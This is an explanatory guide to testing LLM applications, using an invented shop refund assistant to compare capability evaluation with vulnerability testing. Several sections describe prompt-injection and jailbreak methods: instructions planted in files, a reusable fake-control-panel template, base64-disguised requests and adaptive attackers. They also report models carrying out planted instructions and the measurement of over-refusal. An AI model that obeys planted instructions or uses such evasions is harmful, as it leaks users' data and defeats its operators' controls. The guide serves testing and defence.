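# Testing an LLM application before release: capability evaluation, vulnerability testing and synthetic test data

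## The application, its tests and the two questions they answer

An LLM application is a software product built around a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text in response to text. Examples include customer-service chatbots and tools that summarise medical notes. The company building the product often rents the model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic and writes the rest itself. Before release, the company needs to know how well the product does its job and what forbidden things a person could make it do. Ordinary software testing is not enough to answer either question, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input and users can type anything.

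### The parts of an application

In this invented example, an online shop puts a refund assistant on its website. The assistant answers questions about the returns policy, looks up orders and pays refunds of up to $100 without asking staff. In an ordinary request, a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, gives the order number and asks for a refund. The assistant should find the order, check that the policy covers it, refund the price of the kettle and tell the customer. Someone else might claim to work for the shop and ask for the delivery address on another customer's order. The assistant should refuse, whatever reason the person gives.

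The model is only one of the parts that handle these messages. *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the usual components. An input filter first checks the message about the kettle and might remove a card number that the customer pasted in. The model then receives the message together with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the shop ("discuss only our products", "never reveal another customer's details"). A retrieval component searches the shop's documents for the passage on damaged goods and adds it, so that the model can answer from the current policy rather than from what it learned in training. The model can also call tools, which are pieces of code written by the developer. One tool looks up an order by its number and another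 pays a refund. An output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it, and may also check tool calls before they run.

If the shop's $100 refund limit is just in the system prompt, it holds only as long as the model follows the prompt. If the refund tool's code rejects any larger sum, no conversation with the model can get around the limit. Two shops could use the same model and differ only in where they enforce the limit, and only the one relying on the prompt would be losing money on larger refunds.

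### Why a score for the bare model does not describe the product

A shop might reasonably choose a model using the scores that developers publish on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Each score measures the model together with the software that the tester wrapped around it, which engineers call a harness or scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where only the harness changed. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. That difference is about twice as large as the spread between six leading models in the standardised harness, which lay within 4.9 points of one another. *Harness-Bench* (2026) reports gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points between harnesses for nine models on general tasks, and a gap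 of 39.2 points for a Qwen model.

However, the harness sometimes has little effect on accuracy. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports tests of three open models on 642 programming tasks in three harnesses. For two of the models, only one of six comparisons between harnesses showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points. The third model scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness. The harness also affected cost, since one model used twice as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) per solved task in one harness as in another. All three harnesses were general-purpose coding tools, though, so their similar results are weak evidence about a shop's home-made prompt and refund tool.

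A custom prompt can greatly affect a model's test score. *Augur* (2026), which presents a tool for rehearsing reactions to product and policy changes, reports that the same fine-tuned model scored 73% with the product's prompt and 0% with a generic one. Under the generic prompt, the model recommended actions outside the five it was allowed to choose from, so the zero reflected a failure of format and did not measure the model's judgement.

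Retrieval also changes the results, and it can raise or lower accuracy. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five small open models on questions with and without documents. When one of the documents contained the answer, accuracy on harmless questions rose from 4–10% to 82–92%. Accuracy on harmful questions, such as how to build a weapon, also rose, from 26.0% to 90.7% for one model and from 6.4% to 41.3% for another. With random harmless documents, no model scored above 3.2% on the harmful questions, which is lower than any of them scored without documents. The documents came from Wikipedia, so these effects did not depend on planted text. No published score for a model measures how it will behave with the shop's own files.

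*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured the safety scores of six models, both directly and in three scaffolds, using 60,112 scored responses. Two of the scaffolds moved the average score by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate model calls, lowered it by 7.3 points. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), however, the splitting scaffold lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. A shop could not have predicted from the average whether its own model's score would rise or fall, and Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

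A model's resistance to attack also depends on the software around it. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts hostile instructions into text that the application reads. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. In a system that works through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* gives a rate of 0.5% with the product's safeguards on. More recently, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. However, that result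 is for Anthropic's own software, and the refund assistant has different tools and filters. The system prompt also matters. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions of the claude.ai website than through the programming interface without them.

### Test cases, datasets, metrics and judges

The shop therefore has to test the whole assistant. It does this with test cases, each of which pairs one input with an expected answer or a rule for judging the output. OpenAI's developer documentation gives a simple example, in which an application sorts IT support tickets into three classes. The input is a complaint that a monitor won't turn on, the expected answer is "Hardware", and a short program checks whether the output matches that word exactly.

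Besides the message about the kettle, a test case for the refund assistant needs an order record and a returns policy for the assistant to consult. The expected result consists of the right tool call, the right sum and a truthful reply. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, which uses a very similar retail agent as an example, recommends checking separately whether the agent chose the correct tool and whether it passed the correct order number. The reply can be worded correctly in more than one way, so the test case includes a rule for judging it, for example that it must state the amount and promise nothing that the policy does not contain.

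A dataset is a collection of test cases, which IMDA compares to an exam paper with an answer key. A metric is a quantity the tester computes from the results, such as the share of cases in which the assistant refunded the correct amount. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, warn against confusing a metric with the criterion behind it. The shop's criterion is that customers get correct and civil treatment. The share of correct refunds is a proxy for only part of that, since an assistant could score 100% on it while inventing delivery dates.

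The judge decides whether an output passes. It can be a person, a program or another language model, and the literature also calls it a grader, an evaluator or an autograder. A program that compares strings costs little to run and gives the same verdict every time, which suits the support tickets, but it would fail a good reply about the kettle for using different words. For free text, testers usually use people or a language model with written criteria. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, advises testers to check a model judge against human judgements on a representative sample.

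### Capability evaluation and vulnerability testing

Capability evaluation measures how well the application does its intended tasks on inputs that represent ordinary use. For the shop, these include messages about cracked kettles, missing parcels and lost order numbers, in roughly the proportions customers send them. The result is a rate over typical cases. Vulnerability testing searches for inputs, however unusual, that make the application do what its operator forbids. The tester starts from a forbidden result, such as the release of another customer's address, and tries one approach after another to produce it.

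An LLM application can cause harm in ordinary use as well as under attack. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes chatbots that fill gaps with invented answers that sound like policy, and courts, regulators and insurers that leave the business to pay. If a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a late return and it invents a promise of a refund, the failure came from an ordinary question, so the shop should expect to catch it in its capability evaluation.

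It is tempting to equate capability evaluation with benchmarks and vulnerability testing with red teaming, which means probing a system interactively for weaknesses. But whether the inputs are fixed in advance is a matter of method, and either method can serve either purpose:

| | Test cases fixed in advance | Interactive probing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 200 typical refund requests with their correct outcomes | A tester plays a muddled customer who changes the order number halfway through |
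| Forbidden results | 200 stored requests for other customers' data | A tester plays a fraudster and adjusts the story after each refusal |

All four cells have real examples. IMDA lists several benchmarks that consist of attacks, including Microsoft's BIPIA, a set of hostile instructions hidden in content that an application reads. Red teams can also test a system without posing as attackers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team played a chatbot user in distress. In another exercise, the team asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss without specifying their genders, sent each prompt 50 times and counted which genders appeared in each role. IMDA's red-teaming exercise of late 2024, with experts from nine Asian countries, found cultural bias both in everyday use of language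 models and in adversarial scenarios.

### Competing uses of the terms

Published guidance is inconsistent about what counts as red teaming. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a page for developers, distinguishes "evals", which measure whether a system behaves as intended, from red teaming, which probes it under "adversarial, abusive, or unexpected inputs". Unexpected inputs can include those from a confused customer. Elsewhere, OpenAI tells developers to include adversarial cases in their eval data, and it lists jailbreak attempts (efforts to get a model to ignore its safeguards) among the edge cases to cover. A developer who follows both pages will therefore test attacks in both evals and red teaming.

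IMDA is more explicit. It notes that people sometimes assume red teaming is adversarial by default, but it also includes a benign kind, in which testers send harmless or confusing messages and often imitate real users. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not assume hostile intent either. They argue that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user stumbles on it than when an attacker extracts it. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) quotes, defined red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, "most often" by dedicated teams with adversarial methods. The international network, however, defines red-team testing only as adversarial probing. Singapore belongs to that network, so its government has endorsed both IMDA's definition and the network's within a year.

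There is a case for both a narrow and a broad meaning of "red teaming". *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) traces the hostile framing to strategic exercises in adversarial thinking, and argues that it taught people to see harm as something enemies inflict and to overlook the everyday failures that ordinary users meet. That seems a fair criticism of what testers look for, but a broad term is also vague. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that the label now covers so many practices that it is hard to make a precise argument about it, and that automated methods have blurred the line between red teaming and safety benchmarking. If a supplier tells the shop that its assistant "passed red teaming", the shop learns very little unless it also finds out who the testers were pretending to be and what they were trying to obtain.

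AI laboratories also use "capability evaluation" for tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and Carro and colleagues cite a definition that includes dangerous capabilities. Measuring how well a refund assistant handles refunds is a different use of the term.

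## Why a high capability score does not show resistance to attack

Suppose the refund assistant handles 96 of every 100 ordinary requests correctly. This is only weak evidence that it is hard to cheat, because the score is an average over what customers usually send, and an attacker needs only one input that works. The assistant may understand the returns policy and still fail to notice when someone abuses it. Tests on dozens of models have also found little connection between capability and resistance to attack.

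### Two quantities of different kinds

Capability is the expected score over a distribution of ordinary inputs. Call the usual mix of customer messages D, take a message x from it, and let s(x) be the judge's score for the assistant's handling of x, from 0 for a failure to 1 for a pass. Capability is then

C = E[s(x)], with x drawn from D.

E is the expected value, the average over infinitely many messages and over the random variation in the assistant's replies. The shop estimates C by averaging the scores on a sample of test cases. Every kind of failure counts in proportion to how often customers run into it. If one odd phrasing makes the assistant pay a refund twice, and one customer in 100,000 happens to use it, the flaw lowers the score by a thousandth of a percentage point.

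Vulnerability is a probability, and each attack goal (a forbidden result, such as another customer's address) has its own:

V(k) = the probability that an attacker reaches the goal within k attempts.

How rarely customers use the odd phrasing doesn't matter here, because an attacker who discovers it can use it every time. V depends on k and on the attacker's skill and knowledge of the system. It can also differ greatly between goals. For example, the assistant might reveal addresses quite easily but be unable to pay out $500 if the refund tool's own code enforces the limit.

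The simplest case is one in which every attempt has the same chance p of success, whatever happened in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

V(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.5%, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 5% chance of reaching the goal. The chance passes 50% at 139 attempts and reaches about 63% at 200 and 99% at 1,000. A 0.5% failure rate would be excellent on ordinary requests, but if a single attack succeeds at that rate, an attacker who keeps trying for an afternoon or uses a short script will probably succeed.

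### What independence leaves out

Real attempts differ in their chance of success and are not independent. To see the effect, we can put the published success rate for one attempt into the formula and compare the result with the rate testers measured after many attempts. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which reported a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The others come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.

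| Model and test | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding scenarios | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |

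Every measured figure is lower than the prediction because some attack goals are harder to reach than others. If one goal has a 1% chance of success per attempt and another is impossible, the average chance is 0.5%, as in the worked example. After 200 attempts, the attacker has an 87% chance of reaching the first goal and no chance of reaching the second. The average is then 43% instead of the predicted 63%, and it can never rise above 50%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that, on any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with k. Averaged over many problems, that chance can shrink much more slowly, as a power of k, if enough of the problems have a tiny chance of success. A shop that applies the formula to an average success rate will therefore overestimate how many goals an attacker can reach and underestimate the chance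 of reaching the easiest ones.

Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies the refusals can improve the next attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant hostile instructions in material that 13 models would read. Successes mostly rose in proportion to attempts, but against several models they became more frequent partway through, possibly because participants had found a strategy they could reuse. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked with minimal changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. When the organisers sent successful attacks to the same model again, at least half worked a second time on the Claude and GPT models. The value of p for someone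 who copies a working attack from a forum is therefore nearer 50% than 0.5%.

The number of attempts also affects which attacks work best. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports that methods of attacking GPT-4.1-mini changed rank as the number of attempts grew, because some methods gain more from repetition than others. A tester who tries each method once may therefore discard the one that would do the most damage over a thousand tries. The shop can partly control the number of attempts by limiting messages per account, and Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

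### Useful but easily manipulated, or safe and useless

Models with the same capability score can differ widely in how often attacks on them succeed. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on up to 40 computer tasks, such as fixing a broken program or setting up a server, and planted hostile instructions in the files and program output that the models would read. Without an attack, GPT-5.4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each completed 92.5% of the tasks, according to a model judge. The planted instructions succeeded in 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.4, 26.3% for GPT-5 and 41.9% for Gemini.

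GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, slightly more than without an attack. The refund assistant could fail in the same way. If it refunded the cracked kettle correctly but also sent the customer's order history to an address hidden in an attached document, a test case that checks only the refund would record a pass.

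At the other extreme, an assistant could refuse every message. This would block every attack, but it would also prevent customers from getting refunds. No shop would release such an assistant, but milder versions are a real risk, because each additional refusal can only improve a score that counts successful attacks alone. The shop therefore needs to measure over-refusal (declining legitimate requests) separately. A low attack success rate can also be accidental. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, because a spending limit cut its runs short, and they warn against reading the figure as robustness.

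A model can also be both unhelpful and easy to attack. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, completed 17.5% of the tasks, and 29.9% of the attacks on it succeeded. The effect of a defence on the two scores is also hard to predict. On a selection of especially vulnerable tasks, explicit instructions to ignore planted commands cut the average attack success rate of five models from 58.2% to 14.3%. With these instructions, the share of tasks completed rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but fell by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B.

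### How ability can create weakness

Microsoft's red team has seen cases in which a model's skill helps an attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of base64, a way of writing any text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model can often decode base64, so an attacker can use it to disguise a forbidden request. A small model may be unable to decode it, and the team regards testing such "capability constrained" models with advanced encodings as a likely waste of effort. If the shop moved its refund assistant to a larger model, the assistant would probably write better replies, but the shop would also have to test it for a type of attack that could not have worked before.

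Their other example is following instructions, which accounts for most of a language model's usefulness. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at doing what users asked. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this may also make them more susceptible to jailbreaks, which are carefully worded instructions. They give no measurements, but *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) includes a small test of the same idea, alongside a method of training models to resist prompt injection. Of three Llama models without this training, the best at following instructions had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark. The training lowered the rate for all three. The sample is very small and the models may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that developers can train a model to resist attacks while preserving its ability to follow instructions.

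The same applies to the parts of the application outside the model. Giving the assistant a tool that changes delivery addresses would let it complete more requests, but fraudsters could then try to have other people's parcels sent to them.

### What studies across many models have found

In each of three large tests since 2025, higher benchmark scores were only weakly associated with fewer successful attacks.

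*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest test, a public competition held in spring 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, and more than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded. The organisers then ran a selection of 4,700 attacks against 19 models and compared the results with the models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. More capable models tended to be somewhat less vulnerable, but individual models often did not fit this pattern. For example, GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability benchmarks, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack.

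Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between GPQA scores and attack success across 13 models, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). Nguyen and colleagues found −0.28 across 16 models, using MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many academic subjects. A correlation of −1 would mean that attack success fell in a straight line as ability rose, and 0 would mean no linear relation. Ability accounts for about 10% of the variation in attack success in the first study and 8% in the second, calculated by squaring the correlations.

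With so few models, neither study can rule out a stronger effect. For 13 models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of −0.31 runs from about −0.74, which would mean capability gives substantial protection, to about +0.29, which would mean more capable models are slightly easier to attack. The studies therefore don't settle whether capability helps on average, but they do show that it is a poor guide to a particular model's resistance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

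There is better evidence that greater capability protects a model within some model families. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5, the smallest. They conclude that robustness depends more on the family and its training than on raw ability. In *INFUSE*, the larger of two Llama models and the larger of two Gemma models were harder to attack, but the smallest of three Qwen models resisted best, perhaps because it was also the newest. A model's ability relative to the attacker's also seems to matter. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models and found that attack success drops sharply once the target is the more capable of the two. Upgrading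 its model may therefore protect a shop only until attackers upgrade theirs.

Capability is hard to relate to robustness partly because a model has no single level of robustness. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions, the average attack success rate was 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol is the most capable of the three, so greater capability appears to be a slight disadvantage in these tests. The order is reversed on the newer Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna.

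The ranking of two Anthropic models also reversed between tests. On that benchmark, Claude Mythos 5 was harder to attack than Claude Sonnet 5, with attack success rates of 2.6% and 5.9% respectively within 15 attempts. When professional red-teamers attacked the two models as browser agents without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. Changing only where the hostile text appears can also reverse a ranking. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same text, either in a tool's output or in its description. In 44.9% of comparisons between two models, the model that was more robust to the text in the output was less robust to it in the description.

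*Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis of safety benchmarks, found that many safety scores correlate strongly with general capability, so a developer can raise them just by building a more capable model. It recommends measures that separate the two. Calibration error, for example, measures only whether a model is right as often as its stated confidence implies, while the Brier score also improves when the model gets more answers right, because it penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the truth. If the shop picks a model for its high safety score on a benchmark that uses a measure like the Brier score, it may only have measured capability a second time.

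### A wrong answer and a planted file

In November 2022 a passenger, Jake Moffatt, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to the airline's policy page, which the answer linked to, passengers could not claim it after travelling. Air Canada refused Moffatt's claim and later argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

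Moffatt had asked an ordinary question in good faith. A capability evaluation could have caught the error with one test case that paired the question of whether a passenger can claim the fare after the trip with the answer on the policy page. Testers looking for ways to extract other passengers' data would probably have missed it. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been an LLM application, but the same test case would have worked for any chatbot.

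The other case involves Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work. In January 2026, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor showed that a planted file could make the assistant leak private data. They did not use the attack on real customers. An evaluation with ordinary files, however large, would have missed this weakness, because ordinary files do not contain hidden commands. A vulnerability test could have caught it by defining a leak of private data as the forbidden result, then planting instructions in files until one caused it. The refund assistant would need the same test if it reads the photographs and documents that customers attach to their complaints.

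### Whether vulnerability is only capability on harder inputs

One could object that capability tests and vulnerability tests differ only in difficulty. On this view, resisting a fraudster is a task like any other, so the shop could add hostile messages to its dataset, award a point each time the assistant resists and call the average another capability score.

For a fixed set of attacks, this is correct. If H is a distribution of stored hostile messages, the share that the assistant resists is an expected score over H, which has the same form as C. Such a set also becomes less informative over time, as an exam does. Anthropic has stopped reporting results on the benchmark from the 2025 competition because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases and the scores no longer distinguished one release from the next.

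The objection fails when attackers choose each message based on the system's earlier replies, because the shop then cannot write down any H before the attack begins. For the best available attacker, V(k) is the maximum over all ways of choosing k messages, and an average over one stored list can be far below that maximum.

Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models in their competition, and tried them on Claude Opus 4.5. None worked, so a tester with only those attacks would have given Opus 4.5 a perfect score. However, participants who attacked Opus 4.5 directly succeeded on 13 of 37 forbidden behaviours, and their attacks then worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. Participants found those attacks because they could see how Opus 4.5 responded and try something else.

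Many published figures come from tests whose attacks fall between a stored list and a fully responsive attacker. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on the coding scenarios in the table above with an automated attacker that had learned to break earlier models on the same scenarios. The result, 13 broken scenarios out of 40, could therefore be too low for an attacker who studies Opus 5 itself, but it could also be too high for a real attacker, who would not know the scenarios in advance. For scenarios in which the model operates a graphical interface, the automated attacker learned directly on the test cases.

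Resistance to attack could be defined as the expected result against a typical attacker, using a distribution over attackers instead of messages. This is mathematically sound, but the same inputs could no longer be reused to test each new version, as they can for a capability score, because attackers adapt. If the shop collects 200 successful attacks and patches the assistant until it resists all of them, its score on that set rises from 0% to 100%, but an attacker who sees the new refusals will try other messages.

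### Misspellings, leading questions and requests outside the job

Many awkward inputs are not attacks, because the people who send them mean no harm. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested how well models cope with such inputs. They took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, one of professional office work and one of work across several software applications. They made 12 altered versions of each task, with missing, irrelevant or incorrect information in places such as the user's request or the written procedure. Ten models lost an average of 21.8% of their score on the office tasks and 26.4% on the software tasks.

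The original scores also predicted these losses poorly. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on the unaltered office tasks, but Hunyuan lost 15.5% of its score and Qwen lost 43.1%. Models with higher general ability tended to lose less, but the relation was weak and not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues also examined 30 runs across 13 tasks in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered version of a task it had completed in its original form. In these runs, the model rarely questioned the altered information. If the shop tests only with tidy messages and up-to-date documents, its capability score will overstate how well the application performs even with honest customers.

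Misspellings belong in the capability evaluation, at roughly the rate customers make them. A customer who writes "refnud for my ketle" should get the refund. A fraudster who misspells "address" to get past a filter for that word is using an attack technique. The same misspelling can appear in both cases, but the fraudster is trying to reach a forbidden result and will try another spelling if the first one fails.

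Leading questions are harder to classify as capability or vulnerability tests. "You do refund opened headphones, don't you?" could come from a hopeful customer or a dishonest one, and the correct answer is the same for both, so the shop can include the question in its ordinary test cases with the refund policy as the expected answer. If a tester keeps pressing, claims that a manager has already agreed and changes the story after each refusal, the exchange becomes a vulnerability test in which the tester is trying to get an unauthorised refund.

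Someone who asks the refund assistant for help with a tax return has usually just misunderstood what it is for. The assistant should reply politely and explain what it can do, and the shop can score that reply like any other test case. Some requests outside the assistant's job also involve something the shop forbids, such as advice on the dose of a medicine it sells. The shop should use these requests in both kinds of test. A plain question about the dose counts as one case among hundreds in the capability evaluation. In the vulnerability test, the tester rewords the question repeatedly, and the attack succeeds if even one answer gives a dose.

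## Measuring how well the application does its job

Capability is the assistant's average performance on the messages that customers usually send, so the shop first has to find out what those messages are. It then writes test cases in similar proportions, decides what counts as a pass, runs the complete assistant on every case and scores the results.

### From customer messages to a score

The shop has old emails and chat logs from customers its staff helped. Suppose 40% of these messages ask about the returns policy, 30% ask about an order, 20% ask for a refund, and 10% concern things the assistant should not handle, such as a kettle from another shop. A set of 400 test cases in the same proportions would have 160, 120, 80 and 40 cases, respectively. This fits IMDA's rule of thumb of at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. A language model can write many of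 the cases from a few real messages.

The cases for each task should also cover different kinds of customers. Someone who pastes in an order number and asks for a refund is easier to serve than someone who has lost the number and keeps mixing up two parcels.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20–50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which a company can find in its bug tracker and support queue. This is a quick way to find faults, but past failures are probably harder than ordinary messages, so the pass rate on them does not estimate capability. The company can keep these tasks in a separate set and rerun them after each change.

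Anthropic recommends making the pass criteria clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. A criterion such as "the assistant handles the refund well" is too vague for this, and could be replaced with "the assistant refunds $35 to the original card and tells the customer the amount". Writing a reference solution, a known good result that passes every check, also helps because it proves that the task is possible. Published tests are often not prepared this carefully. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong expected answers.

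The shop then runs the assistant with its system prompt, retrieval, tools and filters in place. The refund tool works on a test copy of the order database, which the shop resets before each case so that a refund in one case cannot affect the next case. When a case needs several messages, a second language model can play the customer by following written instructions. Carro and colleagues recommend recording the system's version and settings, including its tools and any limits on use. Without this record, the shop cannot tell whether a later change in the score comes from the assistant or from the test.

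In this example, the assistant passes 376 of the 400 cases, or 94%:

| Task | Cases | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the returns policy | 160 | 155 | 96.9% |
| Questions about an order | 120 | 117 | 97.5% |
| Refunds | 80 | 69 | 86.3% |
| Requests to decline | 40 | 35 | 87.5% |
| All | 400 | 376 | 94.0% |

The average is high because the assistant does well on the most common tasks, but it gets about one refund in seven wrong, and those mistakes cost money. Staff who read the 11 failed refunds might find that in eight of them, the customer had ordered several items and the assistant refunded the whole order. The shop could fix that fault, but could not have found it from the 94% average alone. When Rabanser and colleagues checked customer-service agents for four kinds of violation, including skipped identity checks, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common.

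The overall score is the sum of each task's share of use multiplied by its pass rate, so it changes when the mix of requests changes. If refunds rose from 20% to 40% of messages after Christmas, and questions about policy and orders each fell by ten percentage points, the same assistant would score about 92%. Refunds can also make up a larger share of the tests than of real messages. The shop could run 200 refund cases to measure that task's pass rate more precisely and still give it a weight of 20%.

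### Scoring one answer about a refund

A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks how to get a refund. The shop's staff have written an expected answer based on the current policy. It contains five claims: the customer can have a full refund, the customer must report the damage within 30 days of delivery, the customer must send a photograph, the shop pays the return postage, and the money arrives within five working days.

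The assistant replies: "I'm sorry your kettle arrived cracked. You can have a full refund if you tell us within 30 days of delivery. We'll pay the return postage, and the money will be back on your card within ten working days."

Exact string matching suits the support tickets but is too strict for a reply like this. Metrics that count shared words are more lenient, but they can miss serious errors, since replacing "five" with "ten" changes only one word and makes the promise false. They can also give low scores to answers that have similar meanings but different wording. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, asked a deployed product-documentation assistant 739 questions, ten times each. Answers to the same question had an average similarity of 0.90 on BERTScore, which compares meaning, but only 0.49 on BLEU, which compares wording.

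For longer replies, IMDA suggests splitting the text into separate claims and checking each one. Apart from the apology, the reply about the kettle makes four:

| Claim in the reply | Correct under the current policy? | In the passage that the assistant retrieved? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer can have a full refund | Yes | Yes |
| The customer must report the damage within 30 days | Yes | Yes |
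| The shop pays the return postage | Yes | No |
| The money arrives within ten working days | No | Yes |

Precision is the share of the reply's claims that are correct, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Completeness, also called recall, is the share of the expected claims that the reply gets right. Here it is 3 of 5, or 60%, because the reply leaves out the photograph and gives the wrong time for the payment.

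The shop needs to measure both precision and completeness. A reply that said only "You can have a full refund" would have a precision of 100% and a completeness of 20%. IMDA notes that developers of question-answering applications may care more about precision, because users can ask again when an answer is incomplete. That is reasonable for many questions, and a false promise can be expensive, as Air Canada found. But a customer who has never heard of the photograph rule will not know to ask about it.

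Sometimes there is no expected answer, for example because the policy changes too often for staff to keep one up to date. The shop can still measure grounding, the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved documents support. Suppose the assistant retrieved last year's policy, under which refunds took ten working days, and the passage did not mention postage. Grounding is then 75%, the same as precision, but the ten-day promise counts as grounded even though it is false, and the promise about postage does not, even though it is true. A high grounding score is therefore good evidence of accuracy only if the documents are correct and current.

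These metrics can move in opposite directions. Gupta and colleagues compared their assistant, which decides how often to search, with a simpler version that searches once. The two found the right page about equally often. The assistant's answers were much more comprehensive (97.0% against 74.4%), but fewer of their claims were grounded (82.9% against 95.7%) and slightly fewer were correct (80.9% against 82.8%). A language model graded the answers and its grades were not checked against people's, so the small difference in correctness may not be real. If the shop combined these metrics into one quality score, it could miss that an upgrade had made the assistant's answers more comprehensive but less grounded.

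An assistant could also score perfectly on grounding and completeness by pasting the relevant policy into every reply. IMDA points out this problem for summaries and suggests measuring their length too.

### Questions the assistant should decline

The 40 requests to decline should include some that sound like part of the assistant's job. IMDA gives the example of a user asking a flight-booking application to book a hotel. A customer of the shop might ask whether the manufacturer will repair a three-year-old kettle. If the assistant declines such requests with a fixed message, exact match is a good metric. If it can decline in its own words, a judge has to decide whether the reply is a refusal.

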